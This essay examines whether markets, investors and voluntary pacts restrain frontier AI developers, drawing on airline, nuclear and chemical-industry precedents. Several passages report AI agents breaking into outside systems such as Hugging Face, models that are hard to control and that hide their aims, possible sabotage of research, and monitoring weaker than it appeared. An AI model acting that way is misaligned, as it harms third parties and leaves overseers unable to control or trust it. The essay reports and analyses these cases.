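Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means pursuing aims that their developer didn't intend. In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of the company's safeguards or training.

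METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. That is a serious weakness, because most of the reassurance comes from the models' limited abilities, which are growing quickly. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

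The review is also evidence that Anthropic took some care. Anthropic published a document that critics could examine, showed METR material it kept from the public, and received an unflattering assessment. A company that wanted only to look safe would have had little reason to risk that. But the public had to rely on METR to learn that the monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

Competition limits this kind of openness. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removal may have been a sensible precaution, but it also protected Anthropic's lead and left the public less informed.

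By then, some of the most important decisions about safety concerned models that outsiders couldn't use. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

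Withholding a model from release protects the public from people who would misuse it, but gives much less protection against a model that escapes control. Anthropic acknowledged this when it said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one, so it could withhold every dangerous model from its customers and still be racing its competitors.

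### How much of this rivalry explains

Nobody can observe how the same AI companies would behave without competition. Bennett and colleagues could compare thousands of testing stations, some with many rivals nearby and some with none, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and all of them compete with one another.

The next best evidence comes from comparing one company at different times. OpenAI had almost no close competitors when it spent six months testing GPT-4, and it had many by the time it reportedly allowed only days for testing. Critics would expect this, but between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI also automated more of its tests, released new models more often and learned more about how its models fail. Any of these changes could have shortened testing even without competition.

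Monopolies can be careless too. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear power station and had no competitor when a reactor exploded there in 1986. Officials who wanted to meet production targets, and who kept known design flaws secret from the operators, contributed to the disaster. Removing competition from AI would therefore not guarantee safety, especially if a government or a single company was still determined to build the technology quickly.

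It is just as hard to explain why companies have taken more care. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, and it says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Some of the improvement is therefore a response to legal reform, or preparation for it. The rest might come from pressure by customers or employees, fear of lawsuits or managers' own beliefs. Defenders and critics of markets can't assume that competition caused every published safety framework or every accident.

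The companies' own explanations are the most direct evidence about cause. OpenAI wrote a clause that lets it respond to a less careful rival, and Kaplan gave competition as a reason for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause. Amodei has said that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. These statements deserve some weight because they come from decision-makers. But rivals are also a convenient excuse, since a company looks better if it says it had to keep up than if it admits it wanted to be first.

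Competition has probably made developers less willing to commit to slowing down unless their rivals do too, but there is less evidence that it has made them careless about everything. Companies have added safety frameworks, risk reports and outside evaluators, all of which customers, recruits and governments can see. The worrying reports concern how much time testers get, how managers respond to warnings and how well a company monitors its own models, which outsiders can rarely check. English hospitals in the 1990s similarly improved waiting times while more of their heart attack patients died. A few cases can't establish that AI companies are following the same pattern, and journalists are more likely to hear about hidden failures than hidden successes.

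Embedded evaluators could collect better evidence by recording how long each model spent in testing, which problems staff raised, who decided to release it, and what rivals had released in the previous weeks. If tests repeatedly got shorter just after a competitor's release, and problems that would normally delay a model no longer did, it would be much harder to blame automation or bad luck for the pattern.

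## Do customers and investors punish unsafe AI companies?

A company that secretly cuts safety work saves money only as long as nothing goes wrong. If an accident would drive away customers or sharply lower its share price, the company has a good reason not to make the cuts. Many people who trust markets to manage AI risk expect reputation to work this way.

### What reputation depends on

Reputation restrains a company only if customers learn of a failure, trace it to the right company, care about it, and can switch to a safer one. These conditions usually hold when a restaurant gives its diners food poisoning. But when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the developer's customers may never hear about it. If they do, they may not care much because the computer wasn't theirs, or they may find that other developers' agents do the same.

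Customers can compare how useful two AI models are much more easily than how safe they are. Suppose one model fails at 10 percent of a customer's tasks and another at 5 percent. The customer can be fairly sure which is better after trying a little over 200 tasks on each. Now suppose one model causes a serious security breach once in 100,000 tasks and the other once in 200,000. The customer would need to try more than two million tasks on each to be equally sure.

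An AI company can win customers by showing that its model fixes a bug that a rival's model couldn't, but it can't easily show that its model would never go rogue. After a frightening accident, customers may therefore avoid AI altogether rather than switch to a safer company. Similarly, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, shares in other electricity companies with nuclear plants fell too. This shared risk gives AI developers a reason to share safety techniques, but less reason to pay for developing them.

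Customers dislike refusals, and they can easily see how often a model refuses reasonable requests. But they can't easily tell whether a model refuses less because of better judgement or weaker safeguards.

### What crashes cost airlines

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that accidents had little or no effect on demand for an airline's flights before Congress deregulated the industry, and found only weak signs of an effect afterwards. Yet airlines should have an unusually strong reputational incentive to be safe, because crashes are widely reported, the airline's name is on the plane, and the customers are the people in danger.

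Investors reacted only slightly to airline accidents. According to Moses and Savage's *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Borenstein and Zimmerman found that an airline's shares lost an average of $4.5 million in value after an accident. If a crash killed 100 people, and we value each life at $2 million, the deaths alone would cost society more than forty times as much. Insurance covered most of the airlines' direct costs, so they bore little of that loss themselves.

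An average like this combines crashes that were the airline's fault with crashes that weren't. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) separated the two in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*. The magazine *Regulation* (1987) described research with the same design, in which a crash caused by pilot error cost an airline 2.4 percent of its share value, or $7.3 million. Other crashes had no effect on the share price, even though they also killed passengers and destroyed planes. The fall after pilot error therefore probably came from lost trust or higher insurance premiums. Investors could tell when the airline was to blame, but the penalty was small.

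Aircraft manufacturers lost more, an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, according to *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987). Chalk argued that regulation and lawsuits couldn't explain all of the loss. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but thought short-term trading caused them. They concluded that the losses gave airlines no direct reason to become safer.

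### What recalls cost drug companies and carmakers

The best-known evidence for a large penalty comes from product recalls. In 1985 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that a drug recall cost the company's shareholders about 6 percent of their investment. Car recalls also caused losses, and in both industries the losses were much larger than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products, so investors seemed to expect some lasting damage. Competitors' shares fell too, which suggests that a recall can hurt a whole industry.

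In 1988 George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found little evidence that shareholders in the carmaker or its competitors had lost money. In 1996 Brad Barber and Masako Darrough studied two decades of recalls by American and Japanese carmakers and did find losses. So there is probably a penalty, but its size depends on the product and on how researchers measure it.

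Airlines, drug companies and carmakers also had to meet government safety standards throughout these years. The studies therefore measure how much reputation adds to regulation, and can't show how safe these industries would have been without regulation.

### What AI customers did in 2026

AI customers change suppliers. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year after losing business to Anthropic in coding and among large companies. By autumn, OpenAI had recovered and Anthropic's growth had slowed.

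The recovery came during and after the summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *run-rate revenue* (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was above $40 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the company's fundraising who said this revenue had grown by 70 percent since July. That would bring it to nearly $70 billion, the figure in Dina (2026), *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*.

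The 70 percent figure comes from one unnamed person, while OpenAI was looking for investors. OpenAI might also have grown faster without the incidents. But if many customers left because of them, new business more than made up for the loss.

Customers had little reason to punish OpenAI. Its agents had attacked other organisations' computers, so most customers lost nothing. Anthropic wasn't an obviously safer choice either. Both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Punishing companies for incidents they disclose could also give them a reason to disclose less.

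Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this poor growth by Anthropic's standards. He blames it mainly on people's dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, data retention problems in Claude Fable, and OpenAI's impressive Astra model. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He doesn't attribute the slowdown to Anthropic's own break-ins.

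Some customers do consider safety. Mills reports that some customers see open-weight models as a safer alternative. A business that runs a model on its own computers can keep its data private, and no supplier can change the model without the business's consent. This protects the customer but not necessarily anyone else, since people who download an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

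### A boycott from each side

The clearest case of customers switching for ethical reasons came from a dispute about military use. The American government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

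OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some of its users protested by deleting ChatGPT. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the app nearly quadrupled from one day to the next. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

Ordinary users can react quickly when they understand an issue and have an alternative that differs on it. Anthropic had refused what OpenAI appeared to accept, so choosing between them was much simpler than comparing their safety tests. But deleting a free app takes almost no effort, and the company loses little unless the user was paying. OpenAI's revenue still grew rapidly later in the year, despite the protest.

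The government, a large customer, boycotted Anthropic for imposing limits, which may have been more expensive for the company. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the court case ended, and could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider.

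### Why OpenAI put off its share offering

Altman told *Fortune* in September that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma (2026), *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He wanted to be free to make decisions that didn't obviously benefit OpenAI's business or shareholders.

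OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay going public, and it was already leaning towards a delay in June, before the worst incidents. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reports that advisers were worried about volatile markets and the weak performance of SpaceX's shares, and that Altman insisted on a valuation of at least $1 trillion. OpenAI was losing a lot of money, and the number of ChatGPT users had stopped growing. Safety may still have settled the matter in September.

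Investors apparently weren't put off by the summer's attacks or by OpenAI's decision to withhold a model. They had valued the company at $852 billion in March. Within days of Altman's announcement, they were offering to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina (2026), *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By the end of the month, the company was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. According to The Straits Times, one person said that investors were driving the demand. That same week, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed its internal safety standards.

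They may have seen the attacks partly as evidence of what OpenAI's agents could do. An agent that can break into a well-defended website without instructions is dangerous, but its abilities are also valuable to anyone who can control it.

Investors reacted much more visibly to disappointing financial news. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell 13 percent when reports appeared in June that OpenAI's IPO might slip to 2027. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* says that shares in some of OpenAI's technology partners also fell notably because OpenAI missed its revenue targets.

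### Selling shares in an existential risk

Anthropic went ahead with its own offering. In a leaked draft of its prospectus, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The final version's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

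Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could sabotage its code and research, because its models already wrote much of the code and did a growing share of the research, including research on safety. It also said that models had become better at hiding their aims, that it might become less able to measure whether they were safe, and that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophe.

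It is hard to tell from these warnings what the company believes, because a company that warns investors about a risk is harder to sue for concealing it. The prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. In the same document, Anthropic also told investors that it planned to use AI to make better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Many critics consider that plan especially dangerous.

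Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, but priced them at $83 and sold more than planned (Krudy (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had yet to issue. In May, before the summer's incidents, private investors had valued it at $965 billion (Inquisitr (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares rose another 17 percent to just over $97, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

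Anthropic was still worth less than the $2 trillion some had expected. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, mentions the warnings about humanity, but also investors' worries about spending on data centres, a scandal at Nvidia and the recent election. An investment manager quoted by Krudy worried about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could defend its position against rivals. Fear of a catastrophe may have lowered the price somewhat, but nobody can separate its effect from theirs.

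Researchers will be able to learn more from the next incident because Anthropic now has a daily share price. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in the summer, so researchers couldn't compare prices before and after an attack, as they could for airlines.

Investors could also press an AI company to be careful. A pension fund with shares in Anthropic probably owns shares in many companies that an AI-assisted cyberattack would hurt, so the fund might gain overall if Anthropic gave up some profit to prevent one. But Mowshowitz reports that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of share. Outside shareholders can sell, but they can't easily make the company more careful. The founders' control also protects the company from shareholders who want it to move faster.

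### Why share prices miss a shared catastrophe

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. His company's $1.5 trillion price is very weak evidence of whether investors believe him, even though it may seem strange to pay that much if they do.

Suppose that in ten years an Anthropic share will be worth $200 and a government bond $100 if humanity survives. If it doesn't, both will be worth nothing. The share is therefore worth two bonds today, whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 50 percent. An investor who fears extinction gains nothing by moving money from the share to the bond.

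Investors have more reason to consider disasters that humanity would survive. If an AI-assisted attack killed thousands and governments responded by shutting down the developer, its shares would become worthless while bonds would still pay. But the share price would reflect only the loss of the company, not the harm to everyone else.

### What interest rates can reveal

Extinction risk should make people save less, because they may not be alive in 2050 to spend what they put aside. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which developed an argument they first published in 2023. They pointed out that very good AI would also discourage saving, because people who expect to be much richer later have less need to save now. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Expecting AI to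 cause either extinction or much greater wealth should therefore raise *real interest rates*, which are rates after inflation.

A standard formula for the real interest rate r is

r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ at 0.5 percent and γ at 1, the formula gives:

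| What investors expect over the next thirty years | Growth per person | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth and no risk of extinction | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary growth and a 10% chance of extinction | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary growth and a 25% chance of extinction | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary growth and a 50% chance of extinction | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Very fast growth and no risk of extinction | 10% | 10.5% |

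Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real interest rates have tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth, as the theory predicts. In 2023 they concluded that rates were too low for investors to be expecting either kind of transformative AI soon. In 2025 the US government was still paying only about 2.5 percent above inflation on thirty-year bonds.

That is good evidence that investors didn't expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about whether they feared extinction. Spread over thirty years, even Amodei's highest estimate would add about 1 percentage point to the rate, and his lowest would add less than half a point. Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks can easily move rates by that much, so we couldn't tell from the rate whether bond investors shared Amodei's fears.

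*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's economic model, this means that investors had become less optimistic about growth, or thought that extreme outcomes, whether extinction or extraordinary wealth, had become less likely. A release might have that effect if the AI model was less impressive than investors had feared or hoped. However, there were only a few releases, and other news also affected yields during those weeks.

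Someone who foresees a catastrophe can make money by betting against bonds, but only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. When the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years rises from 2 to 3 percent, its price falls by about a quarter, and anyone who bet against it profits. But if the danger becomes obvious only at the end, the bet never pays, so even well-informed investors have little reason to make it.

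Higher interest rates also can't penalise reckless companies specifically, because if investors came to fear extinction, borrowing would become more expensive for everyone. A careless AI developer would pay the extra interest on its data centres, but so would a careful developer or a family buying a house.

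## Can the companies restrain themselves together?

Customers and investors have put little pressure on AI companies to slow down, and a company that slows down alone can expect to lose business. The leading companies might do better by slowing down together, and in 2026 some of the people who run them asked for help doing so.

### From a staff statement to a White House accord

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, though they didn't yet ask for a slowdown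 itself.

The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the Google vice-president in charge of AI safety. They help decide how fast their companies move, so they are well placed to know how much pressure they are under. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, added that he would like AI companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government gets involved.

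In September Amodei called for the slowdown itself, because AI had been speeding up AI development across the industry since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His version of pacing would let progress continue while giving outside evaluators time to confirm that each model was safe.

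His plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter to the whole plan, because a company is unlikely to hold back for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. But Anthropic and then OpenAI promised only to admit evaluators, which doesn't slow progress.

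On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord has four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outsider should check the same things. An independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them. The companies also agreed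 to meet regularly to set safety standards.

No company faces a penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open turning the measures into law. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Basu reports that Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

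The accord covers how companies check their models, so a company could keep every promise in it while building new models as fast as it can. Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, because better auditing doesn't reduce the commercial reward for a head start. The accord could still make the race somewhat safer if auditors find serious problems and boards are willing to delay a model because of them.

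In November, Amodei outlined a law that would go further. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems keep building better versions of themselves, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. These limits would be common rules of the kind the accord lacks. He said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily.

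### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. If AI companies agreed to delay their new models, a court might treat this much like an agreement among oil companies to pump less oil. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the worst offences.

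Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. A society of American engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, saying that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this ruling arguably prevents officials from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety.

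Fear of lawsuits seems to deter much smaller forms of cooperation. American developers would like to stop Chinese companies from *distilling* their models, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers to copy its abilities cheaply. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. He said members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. Companies can ask the government whether a particular plan is legal, but an answer often takes months. In late 2024 the government also withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

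These companies have a strong commercial reason to stop their rivals from copying them. If antitrust law can prevent them from discussing even that, it could certainly prevent an agreement to slow down. However, Just Security's contributors helped develop the exemption they recommend, and they accept that rivalry between the companies is also part of the problem. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than people assume.

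Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted officials to publish guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Guidance would be easier to change than a law, but it wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement among the companies, but they don't need an exemption from it to ask Congress for a limit on all of them, or to obey one.

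### What the exemption would allow

On 23 July, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about certain dangers from AI and, to reduce those dangers, agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI.

The bill covers theft or misuse of AI by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious damage to infrastructure, loss of human control, and self-improvement that could lead to any of these. It doesn't cover unemployment, so companies couldn't use it to give workers more time to adjust.

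Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before starting a joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing these dangers was essentially their only purpose. Even then, a court could stop them if the government showed that the agreement was likely to increase the dangers overall, for instance because a careless company might overtake the careful ones while they paused.

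A single purpose could be hard to prove, because slowing down together may also save the companies money. In the testing example, each of the three companies gained $7 billion when all of them waited, and a customer could argue in court that this was the real aim. The public would find the purpose even harder to judge, since the bill would keep the companies' notices to the Justice Department secret. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets as conduct that would stay illegal, but the bill states this explicitly only for information sharing. An agreement to delay that was really meant to divide up a market would have to fail the purpose test to be illegal.

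The bill would make it safer to cooperate but wouldn't punish anyone for cheating. Suppose the three companies agree to wait a month and one secretly breaks the agreement. It avoids the $8 billion cost of delay, and the extra risk of catastrophe costs it only $5 billion. It comes out $3 billion ahead, even before it takes any customers from the two that waited. Some companies might keep their word anyway, and embedded evaluators could expose one that didn't. But an exemption would let companies restrain themselves without giving them a strong enough reason to do it.

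### Congress after the November elections

Senators also sought to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The most ambitious proposal for regulation in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft from June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

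Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse. The new majority is unlikely to revive the June draft unchanged. It may want stricter rules, but Trump has resisted new safety regulation and can veto a bill, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each house. A federal limit on the speed of AI development therefore needs either his support or that of many Republicans.

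### What the companies' leaders might want

Some people see the calls for a slowdown as an admission that markets can't manage AI risk. If competition already made companies careful enough, they argue, industry leaders wouldn't ask the government to help them slow down. This argument is strong for the speed of development but weaker for other risks. These companies haven't needed an antitrust exemption to stop their chatbots from giving paying customers bad advice, because customers leave when the advice is bad.

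Others suspect the companies of trying to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the magazine *Washington Monthly*. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors, and stressed that this was his personal opinion.

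Ferguson is right to consider the two requests together. An exemption alone would be a poor way to keep out newcomers, because any company outside the agreement could catch up if the leaders slowed down. Regulation is more likely to protect the leaders, since a company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay for audits that a start-up can't afford. Congress could avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to large developers, as Illinois has done with its audits. If the leading companies fought such a threshold, that would support the suspicion that they wanted protection from competitors.

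Cowen thinks the leaders are sincere about safety but want to win even more, and he would rather judge them by what they spend on computing power. That spending suggests they don't expect a long slowdown. But a company that stopped improving its models would still need a lot of computing power to serve its customers and study safety. The share of computing power that goes to making models more capable would be a better test, and embedded evaluators could measure it if companies let them.

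Amodei's proposal could hurt him, which is a reason to take him at his word. He made it about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when he needed investors to believe in the company's growth, and he was already unpopular with the administration. A slowdown would also be expensive for a company near the front of the race. Still, he gave up much less by proposing a limit on everybody than he would have by slowing down alone, which he didn't offer to do.

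These motives can coexist. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1973 that hockey players who chose to play without helmets might still vote for a rule that made everyone wear one. Players could see and hear slightly better without a helmet, so nobody wanted to be the only one wearing one. A player who voted for the rule would have been acting out of self-interest, but his concern about head injuries would also have been sincere. In several of the race models, AI companies are in the same position and would all gain from a limit that applied to all of them. That a rule would benefit the companies is therefore only weak evidence against it, but it is a reason to have someone else write the rule, because the version that is best for the companies takes no account of harm to anyone else.

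### The argument about China

The main objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead, because Congress can't make Chinese companies slow down too.

The head of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and are now only 4 to 6 months ahead. Suppose the lead is five months and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If American companies slowed to half speed and Chinese companies didn't, China would catch up after ten months, and the Americans would have gained five months for safety work. That is only part of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

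This calculation probably exaggerates how quickly China would catch up, because it assumes that Chinese companies don't depend on American progress. Just Security attributes much of the narrowing to distillation, and reports that a White House official said Moonshot distilled Claude Fable while developing Kimi K3. A company that learns from its rivals' models will find it harder to overtake them than to catch up. If American companies kept their best models from the public for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. But one released model might be enough to copy from, so every leading American company would have to do this, and they would again need to coordinate, this time to preserve their lead.

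Amodei wants to keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement on safety. He welcomed a hotline that the White House arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. A shared limit on the pace of AI development would demand much more than a hotline, because each country would have to check what the other was doing in its data centres.

The objection matters more if the worst outcome is an authoritarian government getting the most powerful AI, because an American slowdown could make that more likely. It matters less if the worst outcome is an AI system that escapes human control, since a reckless American company could cause the same catastrophe as a Chinese one. Someone who fears both has to weigh the safety gained from a few more months against the risk of losing the lead.

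### Two industries that policed themselves

Nuclear power offers a precedent for rival AI companies policing one another. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident, sends inspectors to each plant for days or weeks. It doesn't publish the plants' grades, but it has shared them at meetings of the companies' chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant got a bad grade has to face the others. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that the companies cared because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country.

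American reactors became much more reliable. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute relied on the government to make pressure from other companies work. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left.

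Most of the operators were local monopolies at the time, so they could share what they learned without losing customers. Competition didn't necessarily ruin this arrangement. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety didn't get worse at those plants and improved by some measures. An unplanned shutdown stops a plant from earning money, so some of what made the plants safer also made them more profitable.

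The chemical industry tried self-regulation with fewer checks. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association later adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required all members to follow principles on pollution, safety and openness. In its first decade, the programme didn't require outside inspections, and the association didn't expel anyone for ignoring the principles.

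*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business. After the programme began, they improved no faster than companies outside it, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Membership may have helped polluters look responsible. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

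Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut its accidents by more than half. An explosion can destroy the company's own factory and damage the whole industry's reputation, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who may not notice it. Even a weak programme may therefore help companies prevent the harms they already have some reason to fear.

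| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the companies | Inspectors from an industry body | Mostly the companies themselves | Internal teams, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| What a company risks by failing | Pressure from other companies and higher insurance costs | Very little | No formal penalty |
| Government power behind it | A federal regulator can close the plant | Ordinary environmental and safety law | No federal licence for AI models |

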